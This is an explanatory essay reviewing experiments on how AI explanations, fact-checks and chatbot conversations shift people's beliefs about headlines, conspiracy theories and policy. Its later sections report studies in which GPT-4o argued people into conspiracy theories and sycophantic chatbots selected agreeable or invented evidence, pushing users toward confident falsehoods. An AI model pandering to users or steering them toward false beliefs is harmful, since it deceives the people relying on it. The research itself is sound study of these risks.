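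This result may reflect the particular headlines used, because only four of the wrong explanations for false headlines were classed as valid and seven as invalid. Some of the classifications are also debatable. One false headline said that Putin had bombed a villa in Ukraine belonging to Joe Biden. The explanation said that bombs had hit a road running past a village where Biden owned a villa. The researchers classed this as valid, although the bombs could have hit the road and missed the villa.

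The analysis behind the −0.35 estimate probably also included people who saw a verdict without reasons, in which case the estimate does not isolate the effect of logic. Danry and colleagues say they included only people who saw explanations, but the published results list all 11,780 headline ratings. The coefficients imply average ratings for false headlines of 2.58 after valid wrong explanations and 2.35 after invalid ones. Both are below 2.64, the average for everyone who saw a wrong explanation, which is impossible if the analysis covered only those people.

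In another analysis in the paper's earlier version, GPT-4 estimated from 0 to 1 how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its verdict. Going from 0 to 1 raised belief in a false headline by 1.26 points. It changed belief in a true headline by only about −0.10 points, because the reported −1.36 is another interaction term and has to be added to the 1.26. The two analyses suggest that good logic may help a false claim more than it helps to discredit a true one. Perhaps people need a reason to believe something odd but will doubt a headline they were unsure about after any objection.

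People who felt they knew more about a topic did not resist wrong explanations better. Danry and colleagues report that self-rated knowledge was linked to higher belief in false headlines after a wrong explanation (0.18, p = 0.02), and suggest overconfidence as a cause. The 0.18 is also a difference between conditions. With a wrong verdict alone, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.16 points less. With reasons added, they believed them 0.05 points less. The reasons therefore removed most of their small advantage, but did not make them believe false headlines more than other participants did.

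Participants who trusted the AI system more were more likely to follow its wrong verdicts, and explanations did not significantly strengthen this link. However, participants answered the trust questions after the headline task, so accepting the system's verdicts could have led them to rate it as more capable. Scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to question an intuitive first answer, were not significantly linked to resisting wrong verdicts or wrong explanations.

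### ChatGPT as a fact-checker

Danry and colleagues set how often the AI in their experiment was wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used whatever answers ChatGPT gave. They recruited 2,159 people, matched to the US population on characteristics such as age and party, and showed them 40 published political headlines. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it on social media.

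The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true. Some participants always saw its answer below the headline, some could click to reveal it, and a control group saw only the headlines. At the request of reviewers, the researchers added a group that saw fact checks written by humans. The final paper appeared in *PNAS* in December 2024.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true, was unsure about 13, and called four false, which were its only clear mistakes. Because it never called a false headline true, the experiment cannot show what happens when a chatbot endorses a falsehood.

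ChatGPT did not improve discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines, even though most of its verdicts on false headlines were right. Among people who always saw its answers, the gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who could choose whether to see them, it was 0.3 points smaller.

Belief in some headlines changed by more than the average. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12. The next table uses the paper's regression estimates, which differ slightly from these figures because they adjust for age and education. The last column gives each group's contribution to the overall change in discernment, taking into account the number of headlines.

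| Headline and ChatGPT's answer | Headlines | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |

The four mislabelled headlines account for only about half of the 4.5-point fall. About as much comes from the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT identified correctly, which people believed slightly *more* after seeing its answer. DeVerna and colleagues found this increase statistically significant in the regression but not in their main analysis, and left it out of their main results. It may only mean that the people who saw ChatGPT's answers happened to be a little readier to answer "yes" than the control group. In that case, the actual effect of ChatGPT's uncertainty on the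 two remaining false headlines would be closer to 7 points than 10, and the effect of its mistakes on the true headlines would be somewhat larger than 12.

Wrong verdicts affected what people believed more than what they would share. Calling a true headline false did not reduce people's willingness to share it, but calling one true increased it by 11 points.

Human fact checks improved discernment by 18 points, but this does not show that people distrust AI, because the human fact checks also differed in content. They began with a clear, correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, whereas ChatGPT was unsure about most of the true headlines. The researchers also tested the human fact checks about a year after the other conditions, with different participants. A fairer comparison would label identical text as written by a human or by AI.

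DeVerna and colleagues' design doesn't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the reasons, because no participant saw the verdict alone. When belief in a true headline fell, people may have been responding to ChatGPT's arguments or just to the word "false". Experiments that compare explanations with search engines, such as Si, Goyal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, have the same problem. The model is also out of date, as DeVerna acknowledges in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. A current chatbot that searches the web should give far fewer "unsure" verdicts on recent headlines, so the effects found for particular verdicts are more likely than the overall result to carry over to new systems.

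### People who chose to look

One group could click to see ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people in this group who opened its answer were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who left the answer closed. This looks like confirmation bias, as if they had read the correction and rejected it.

But showing people the same answers without giving them a choice raised belief by only about 3 points. Most of the 29-point gap must therefore come from differences in who chose to look or in which headlines they looked up. About half the participants opened nearly every answer, 37 out of 40 on average, while the rest opened seven or eight. The comparison is therefore largely between these two groups, and people who opened nearly every answer may also have been more inclined to believe headlines in general.

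DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had already made up their minds and looked at the AI's answer to confirm what they thought or to see whether the AI was wrong. That would be searching for agreeable evidence, the first half of Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias. To test this, researchers would need to ask people what they believe before offering them the button, then see whether each person opens more answers for headlines they believe.

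### More persuasive and more detailed explanations

If reasons make a wrong verdict more convincing, better-written reasons might do so even more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, with 320 people and predictions from GPT-4o. Participants read a short profile and judged either whether a student had passed a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. One group saw only the model's prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

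Unlike in the previous experiments, the explanations here supported predictions the model had actually made. The model was right about two-thirds of the time for students and about three-quarters of the time for incomes.

Explanations made people follow the model more often but did not make them more accurate. Reliance was highest with neutral explanations, the only kind that increased it significantly compared with the prediction alone, and tapered off with extreme ones. The researchers had expected reliance to grow as the text became more persuasive. The exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme versions may have put people off. The extreme versions also slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared.

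People can follow a mostly correct model more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose the model is right 70 percent of the time, and an explanation makes people 3 percentage points more likely to follow its correct predictions and 7 points more likely to follow its wrong ones. They gain 2.1 points of accuracy from the correct predictions (0.7 × 3) and lose 2.1 points from the wrong ones (0.3 × 7). For accuracy to stay level in this case, reliance on wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as reliance on correct ones.

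An exploratory analysis suggested that people who saw only predictions followed the correct ones noticeably more often than the wrong ones. It also suggested that when explanations were added, much of the increase in reliance came from people following wrong predictions. This is *over-reliance*, accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. The explanations seem to have made it harder for people to tell when to ignore the model, even though they could learn from its mistakes during the task. But participants did not make a judgment before seeing the prediction, and some of them would have chosen the same wrong answer without any help.

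*The explanation makes sense*, the study mentioned earlier, compared brief and detailed explanations. Its 124 participants classified news articles as politically left, center or right and rated their confidence, both before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Confidence rose significantly whether or not GPT-4's label matched the reference label. People who saw detailed explanations had about three times the odds of changing their answer as people who saw brief ones. For example, if 10 percent of answers changed after brief explanations, three times the odds would mean 25 percent changed after detailed ones.

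The reference labels came from the publisher's general political leaning, but a right-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article. When GPT-4 disagreed with the reference label, it may have been describing the article correctly, so the result doesn't prove that people became more confident in mistakes. Answering the same question twice can also raise confidence. And since GPT-4's label could differ between the brief and detailed versions, some people may have switched after a detailed explanation because they disagreed with its label rather than because it gave more reasons.

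### What the averages say about prior beliefs

Danry and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasons make a wrong verdict more persuasive, and the other experiments show that people often follow a model's mistakes. Neither finding tells us whether people give extra weight to explanations that agree with them. An average effect can come from many different patterns. Suppose that 20 percent of readers already believe a false headline, and that a wrong explanation raises average belief by 0.68 points, as in Danry and colleagues' experiment. Three very different groups of readers would all produce that average:

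| | Movement among the 20% who believed the headline | Movement among the 80% who doubted it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal movement | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Believers move further | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Doubters move further | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Confirmation bias would produce the second pattern and deference the third, but to tell them apart we need to know what each reader believed first.

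The starting points calculated earlier show that most readers who saw wrong explanations for false headlines already doubted the headline. The average increase in belief therefore mainly measures how well the explanations persuaded people to give up a correct belief, which is the top right cell of the four-case table. It provides little evidence about readers who were already mistaken, like the watermelon reader. For true headlines, the average starting point was close to the middle of the scale, so the readers were probably a more even mix of believers and doubters.

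Danry and colleagues did not analyse the results by prior belief, but recommend that future studies do so. Self-rated knowledge is not a substitute for prior belief, because someone who feels well informed about a topic may either believe or doubt a particular headline.

DeVerna and colleagues came closer by testing whether the effects of ChatGPT's answers depended on whether a headline favoured the participant's party. If partisans give extra weight to verdicts they like, a "false" verdict should lower belief in a true headline more when the headline favours the other party. They found no significant difference of this kind in belief, either overall or for any of ChatGPT's verdicts.

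But party is a weak stand-in for prior belief in this experiment. In the control group, people were only 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to believe a headline that favoured the other side, so many Democrats and Republicans started with the same opinion of a headline. Comparing the parties would therefore understate any difference between believers and doubters. With only four mislabelled headlines, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

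Marusich and colleagues could not have run such an analysis because they had no first judgments. Danry and colleagues collected first ratings and made their data public, so anyone could use them to run the interaction test. They could also compare the 300 people who saw reasons with the 289 who did not, to see whether reasons make confirmation bias stronger. The analysis would need to account for the slider, which started at each person's previous answer and so made it easy to leave a rating unchanged. It would probably work better for true headlines, because few participants are likely to have initially believed false ones, such as the claim that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay.

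## Checking whether the response depends on prior belief and political identity

Several recent experiments come close to testing whether the same explanation changes believers' views more than doubters' views. Some recorded people's politics, and others how strongly people believed a claim before a chatbot argued about it.

Researchers disagree about how much prior attitudes and politics affect whether corrections work. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) says that prior attitudes and partisan alignment limit what fact checks can achieve. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, cite many studies in which politics made little or no difference.

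Dependence on agreement is hard to check partly because "agreement" can mean three things. A reader may share the politics of the system that wrote an explanation, she may like what a news item implies, or she may already believe what the explanation argues for. Only the third makes an explanation congruent in the sense used so far. Politics is easier to record than prior belief, though, and most of these experiments start with it.

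### Fact checks from chatbots with political leanings

He and colleagues built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning outlook. The other was restricted to right-leaning outlets and instructed to reflect a right-leaning outlook. Both had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

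In the first study, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They discussed four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, then rated each headline again. In the second study, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, Study 1 | Change in trust, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
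| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong verdicts also changed trust, much as ChatGPT's mistakes lowered belief in true headlines in a study by DeVerna and colleagues. A wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about a point, but raised trust in a false one by less than half a point.

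The chatbots' politics affected trust much less than their verdicts did. Participants placed themselves and each chatbot on a seven-point political scale. For false headlines, the distance between the two placements had no detectable effect on how trust changed. For true headlines, trust rose slightly more when the chatbot's intended leaning matched the participant's. If we drew one rating at random from the matching cases and one from the rest, the matching case would show the larger rise 11 percentage points more often than the other would.

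The difference was larger for true headlines that favoured the other side. In the Study 1 regression, each extra point of political distance between the reader and the chatbot changes the gain in trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × the reader's distance from the headline. If the headline is four points from the reader's politics, a chatbot that is also four points away should raise trust by about 0.4 less than one that shares the reader's views, a difference of nearly half the average gain.

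In a direct comparison of groups, however, the most politically distant chatbots did worse for these headlines than those at a middling distance, but not detectably worse than the closest ones. If shared politics made a fact check persuasive, the closest chatbots should have done best. Participants also judged the chatbots' politics after using them, so an unwelcome verdict may have made a chatbot seem more distant. The comparison by intended leaning avoids this problem, and it showed only the small difference.

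The most worrying case is a false headline that a reader is inclined to believe and a chatbot calls true, but there is little evidence about it. The chatbots correctly labelled 85 to 91 percent of false headlines, so roughly 150 to 200 conversations in Study 1 had a wrong or inconclusive verdict. He and colleagues did not split these conversations by politics. Their finding about false headlines therefore mostly describes cases where the chatbot correctly called the headline false. They also analysed the results by political distance rather than by how much each person initially trusted the headline.

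One result from Study 2 is hard to interpret. He and colleagues write that trust fell less for false headlines that suited the reader's politics, as confirmation bias would predict. But they report a coefficient of +0.157 for political distance from the headline, which means trust fell less for false headlines that suited the other side. This is probably because people had little trust in those headlines to begin with.

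The scoring might explain the contradiction. Headlines that favoured Democrats got high scores, and if conservative participants also got high scores, the variable measured political closeness instead of distance. The Study 1 result for true headlines would then also have to be interpreted the opposite way.

People sought agreeable evidence by choosing a chatbot from their own political side. In Study 2, 89 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, after seeing only a list of example outlets for each. In Study 1, people had to use both chatbots, and the results suggest that they judged agreeable evidence only slightly more favorably, if at all.

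Research on fact-checking organisations with political leanings supports the same conclusion. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that warnings from these organisations can correct people's false beliefs. The researchers analysed data from 216 people, a sample chosen to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between friendly and hostile fact-checkers.

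### Telling people that a chatbot is biased against them

Participants in those studies had to infer a chatbot's politics from its sources and answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) stated the bias outright. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

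Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen and a quarter read a general statement that AI systems can be biased. Everyone else read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Half of these people also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, beside a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Cut in persuasion |
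|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9 to 35%) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16 to 40%) |

The general warning made no detectable difference. The strongest warning reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 percent, but nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

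In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive of what ChatGPT wrote. On average, people still moved toward the correction, so the arguing did not lead to a backfire effect.

Discounting a biased source can be sound reasoning. Suppose a Democrat who favours rent control reads that ChatGPT leans right, and ChatGPT then criticises rent control. A right-leaning system might do that whether or not the policy works, so she has reason to give the argument less weight. If she also believes that tax cuts pay for themselves and ChatGPT argues that they don't, she should find that argument *more* convincing, because it goes against the system's supposed bias.

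DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warning reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the participant's party. Many people seem to have trusted the chatbot less in general, without considering which side its bias would favour. However, no group read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the experiment can't show whether people object to any political bias or only to bias against their side.

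A well-known chatbot may have a political reputation even if participants receive no warning about it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans on fact checks by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and by its competitor Perplexity. When participants knew which model had written the fact check, their responses to Grok split along party lines, but their responses to Perplexity did not. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had no such reputation, which may be one reason their politics mattered so little.

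The same paper shows that people can easily encounter conflicting explanations. When both chatbots had fact-checked the same post on X, one called it true and the other called it false 13.6 percent of the time.

### When the news or the argument takes a side

Politics can also affect how people judge a news item, whoever checks it. Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* describes an experiment at Luiss University in Rome in which 76 people judged 30 short news items as true or false and earned money for correct answers. Participants first gave their views on immigration, economic policy, foreign policy and LGBT rights. Manghi rescaled their answers to run from −1 to 1 and coded each news item −1 or +1, according to which side it would support if true.

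The product of a person's position and the item's code measures how well the item suits her politics. Manghi's index keeps this product for false items and reverses its sign for true ones, so it is positive when a mistake would suit her politics, either accepting a false story that fits them or rejecting a true one that doesn't. For someone halfway between the middle and one end of the scale, the index is either +0.5 or −0.5. The chance of an error was 7.8 percentage points higher at +0.5 than at −0.5, and the overall error rate was about 18 percent.

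The experiment had three parts, always in the same order. The false items in the first part came from people, and those in the second and third came from ChatGPT, though participants did not know this. In the third part, participants also saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each item was true, but no reasons for the estimate. The same shift on the index was associated with an increase in error of 6.3 points in the first part, 1.3 in the second and 15.2 in the third.

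Manghi suggests that the visible AI made people more sceptical, mainly of unwelcome news. But the mix of topics also changed. Items about LGBT rights made up 18 percent of the first part, 7 percent of the second and 36 percent of the third, so their share rose and fell with the link between politics and error. If people's politics had more effect on their judgement of those items than of others, the mix of topics could explain the whole pattern. Manghi's adjustments allow for some topics being harder than others, but not for politics mattering more on some topics. Anyone could check this, because the data are public.

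Even without that problem, the index would not isolate confirmation bias. Someone who thinks immigration is straining public services has a reason to find another report of strain plausible, so she will be fooled more often by false reports of that kind even if she weighs all evidence fairly. In the log-odds formula, her politics affects her prior but need not affect *w*, the weight she gives to new evidence. Participants also judged each item only once, so we can't tell how much the AI's estimate changed their judgments.

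In a larger experiment, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a language model. For each topic, the researchers randomly varied whether the model leaned conservative or liberal and whether it was instructed to argue for that side. Instructed models moved people's positions by more than 10 percentage points compared with uninstructed ones, which had no detectable effect.

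People changed their views less when the model argued against their own party, as confirmation bias predicts. Aldahoul and colleagues had expected the opposite. No other participant characteristic remained significant in the combined analysis after they corrected for multiple tests.

The participants stated their position only after each conversation, so their party has to serve as a proxy for their prior belief. A Democrat may also reject a conservative argument because they know more objections to it than a Republican does. Policy proposals have no correct label, so none of the arguments counts as a wrong-way explanation.

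### Arguing both ways with people who are unsure

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured belief in the claim itself. Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 percent. Each participant then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

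| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguments for the theory (points) | Change after arguments against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about as far toward a conspiracy theory as away from it. Ordinary persuasion should affect people near the middle of the scale this way. The watermelon reader, at 60 percent, would have been unsure enough to take part. If she resembles these participants, an equally forceful paragraph saying the seeds are harmless might have lowered her belief about as much as the chatbot's paragraph raised it.

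In the first experiment, large shifts were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory, a difference the averages do not show. Of these people, 16 percent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent of those who heard arguments for their theory. Small shifts were more common among people who heard arguments for their theory.

In the third experiment, the instruction to be accurate more than halved the effect of arguing for a conspiracy and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. Someone who saw only this experiment might conclude that people resist being talked into conspiracy theories. Yet similar people had shown no such resistance when the model could use any argument it liked. The main difference was in the strength of the arguments. (In about 15 percent of conversations, the model also failed to argue for the theory as instructed.)

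People who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points and ended 3.2 points below where it started.

This debriefing worked better than the one in Anderson and colleagues' firefighter experiment, perhaps because it included a specific rebuttal. However, the researchers had just told participants that the earlier claims were misleading, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The rebuttal also came immediately, and the experiments did not measure whether the correction lasted.

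An exploratory analysis hints at confirmation bias. Before the conversation, participants answered 15 questions about their general tendency to believe conspiracy theories. In all three experiments, arguments against a theory were less persuasive, relative to arguments for it, to participants with a stronger tendency. Political ideology had an effect only in the first experiment.

The result for conspiracy-minded people fits the theory that they give extra weight to arguments that agree with their beliefs. They may also think governments lie more often than other people do, in which case they could reasonably treat official evidence as weaker.

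These experiments randomly assigned people to either side of the same claim, as a test of confirmation bias requires, but they excluded people with strong prior beliefs, who matter most for such a test. Someone at 50 percent has no belief to reinforce, and someone at 75 percent has a fairly mild one. Costello and colleagues restricted the range of beliefs on purpose, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

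### Arguing against people who believe

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people with much firmer beliefs. Their two experiments included 2,193 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated it at least 50 percent, with an average of about 81 percent. In the second experiment, a conversation in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory lowered belief by 14.6 points. Belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

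The strength of a person's prior belief made no detectable difference to this effect. For each additional standard deviation of initial belief (about 15 points), the effect was 0.86 points smaller, with a 95 percent interval from 3.77 points smaller to 2.04 points larger. The best estimate is therefore that the conversation lowers the rating of someone who starts at 96 percent by 1.7 points less than that of someone who starts at 66 percent. The interval for this difference runs from 7.5 points less, which is more than half the average effect, to 4 points more.

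A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference by about ten to one. The strength of this evidence depends on how large a difference the researchers assumed in the alternative hypothesis.

Even a precise estimate of zero would not have ruled out confirmation bias. Everyone heard arguments against what they believed, so *prior × direction* was always −1 and the interaction b₃ can't be estimated. A reader who gives every unwelcome argument half the weight it deserves, whether she is 66 or 96 percent sure, is biased but doesn't resist more when she is surer. The result bears instead on whether firm believers resist evidence more than people who are less sure.

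The null result is stronger evidence against that idea than it appears. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 moves an unbiased reader from 81 to 68 percent, which is close to the average effect in the experiment. It would move a reader at 66 percent to 49, but a reader at 96 percent only to 92. If everyone were unbiased and saw the same strength in the argument, the effect would therefore be about 13 points smaller for the second reader than for the first, and a difference that large is well outside the interval. Firm believers seem to have moved further than Bayes' rule predicts.

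These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that firm believers ignore counterevidence, but they don't prove that those believers overreacted to it. A rating of 96 on a slider may not mean an exact probability, and the average combines very different responses. About 23 percent of people who began above the midpoint ended below it.

Several other estimates suggest resistance, but not conclusively. The conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who considered the theory very important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points among everyone else. It was 4.5 points less effective for Republicans than for Democrats. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the interval for the party difference runs from 10.2 points less effective to 1.2 points more effective.

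People who had found earlier counterarguments weak responded significantly less, by 3.5 points per standard deviation. This could equally reflect motivated dismissal, knowledge of good answers to the usual objections, or chance, since the researchers tested many characteristics.

Trust in AI made a clearer difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined their second experiment with two earlier ones (2,594 people in total) and found that each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about 2.1 points to the effect. But deference alone can't explain the results. In the first experiment, a version of the AI that called the theory false but was instructed to avoid evidence and reasoning lowered belief by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual version.

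### What the pattern leaves open

The interaction test needs people on both sides of a claim and explanations in both directions. None of these experiments fully combines the two.

| Experiment | People on both sides of the claim? | Arguments in both directions? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes, but not analysed by initial trust | Few against the correct label |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No, all held the misconception | No, all against it |
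| Manghi | Measured only by political position | No arguments, only a probability |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Measured only by party | Yes |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Only mild leanings | Yes |
| *Just the Facts* | No, all leaned toward believing | No, all against it |

Sharing the *system's* political leaning had the clearest effect when people knew, or had just read, what that leaning was. When they had to infer it from the system's sources, the effect was small and appeared mainly for true headlines. Agreeing with the *argument* mattered in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment and, less directly, among people inclined toward conspiracy theories. Confirmation bias could explain both findings, but so could differences in background knowledge.

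Several of the null results are too imprecise to be evidence of no effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans in how much the warning reduced persuasion. The standard error for the strongest warning's overall effect was 0.086 points. If the two groups are about the same size, the standard error for the difference in effect between them is roughly twice that, or 0.17 points. The experiment could then reliably detect only a difference of about 0.5 points or more, which is larger than the warning's overall effect of 0.34 points. The warning could have reduced persuasion twice as much among strong partisans without the experiment detecting the difference.

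Imprecise estimates can also make two experiments seem to disagree. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect. The best estimate was that the warning reduced the average effect of 10.9 points by 1.8, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. A 28 percent cut, like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found, would have been about 3 points, which is within that interval. A warning about persuasion might therefore reduce the effect as much as a warning about politics does, or not at all.

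Most of this evidence comes from conversations, but a reader often sees an explanation as a single block of text. *Just the Facts* partly addresses this difference, because one group in its second experiment received a single message instead of a dialogue. The message lowered belief by 11.8 points, an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent).

That message responded to the reasons each person had given for believing the theory, which an ordinary explanation of a news claim does not do. If confirmation bias works by making people think of objections to unwelcome text, a model can answer those objections in a conversation, while a fixed explanation might meet more resistance. A model in conversation may also drift toward the user's opinion, which would change the explanation as well as the response to it.

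A direct test could combine the strengths of the last two designs. Researchers would recruit people whose belief in a claim ranges from 0 to 100 percent, write one fixed explanation for each side, and randomly assign each person to read one explanation or neither. Believers and doubters in the same group would then see identical text, though the researchers would still need to measure what participants already knew about the claim.

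## Explanations fitted to what the reader already believes

A printed explanation is the same for everyone, but a chatbot writes its answer after seeing the question. The reader who asked why watermelon seeds are harmful gave the chatbot a clue to her belief. If chatbots tend to choose arguments that fit what the person asking already believes, a false belief can grow stronger even in someone who weighs every argument fairly.

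*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users without good reason. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers measure it in very different ways, from whether a model accepts a false claim to whether it takes someone's side in a personal quarrel. The evidence a chatbot includes or leaves out matters most for reinforcing a reader's prior beliefs.

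### A fair reader who sees half the facts

Suppose a reader is 60 percent sure that watermelon seeds are harmful, and a chatbot could mention ten facts about them. Five suggest harm, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and five suggest safety, each with a ratio of 1/1.5. The facts cancel out, so if she saw all ten, she should stay at 60 percent. But the chatbot answers her question with only the five that suggest harm. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 11.4, and she ends up 92 percent sure.

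A second reader, who starts at 40 percent, asks why the seeds are safe. He gets the other five facts and falls to 8 percent. The gap between the two readers has grown from 20 to 84 points, although every fact was true and both readers gave each one its full weight.

The readers mistakenly assumed that the chatbot had picked its facts without regard to what they thought. Suppose each available fact has a 3 in 5 chance of suggesting harm if the seeds are harmful and a 2 in 5 chance if they are safe, and the chatbot mentions a fact that suggests harm whenever it has one. The more facts it can choose from, the weaker the evidence of harm the mentioned fact provides.

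| Facts the chatbot can choose from | Likelihood ratio of one agreeable fact | Where a reader at 60% should end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 69% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 66% |
| 5 | 1.07 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 60% |

The probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 come from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. The user started out 50 percent sure of a falsehood, then voiced an opinion in each of 100 rounds and received one piece of evidence in reply. When the chatbot always pandered and could invent evidence, half the simulated users became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

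Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this rarer but did not prevent it. Warning users did not prevent it either, even though they then tried to work out from the conversation how often the chatbot pandered. Warned users were misled more often by a chatbot that selected true facts than by one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Costello and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did something similar with real people in their conspiracy-theory experiments, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context when it had to stay accurate.

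Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyze a chatbot that draws its examples from whatever hypothesis a person voices. They prove that if people voice each hypothesis with probability equal to their belief in it, the average belief across people does not change. Individuals still become more confident, some in the truth and others in a mistake, so an experiment that reports only average belief could miss the effect completely.

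They tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied each new sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5 | −56.8 |
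| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8 | not reported |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9 | +5.4 |

As in Wason's original task, sequences that fitted a wrong guess gave people no reason to doubt it. People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one set up to choose sequences that fitted their guesses.

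Participants rated their confidence in whatever guess they held at the time, so the fall of 56.8 points mixes doubt about old guesses with doubt about new ones. About 16 percent of the random-numbers group also gave no final rating, compared with 2 percent of the group that saw agreeable sequences. Nobody has a long-held belief about a number rule, so the task shows how selection can create false confidence but provides little evidence about strong convictions.

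### How far models follow a stated belief

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (August 2026) tested how much a user's opinion affects a model's verdict in *Confirming Our Biases?*. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and put each to six models ten times. Every prompt began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half also included an instruction to focus on reasons that either supported or challenged the user's view.

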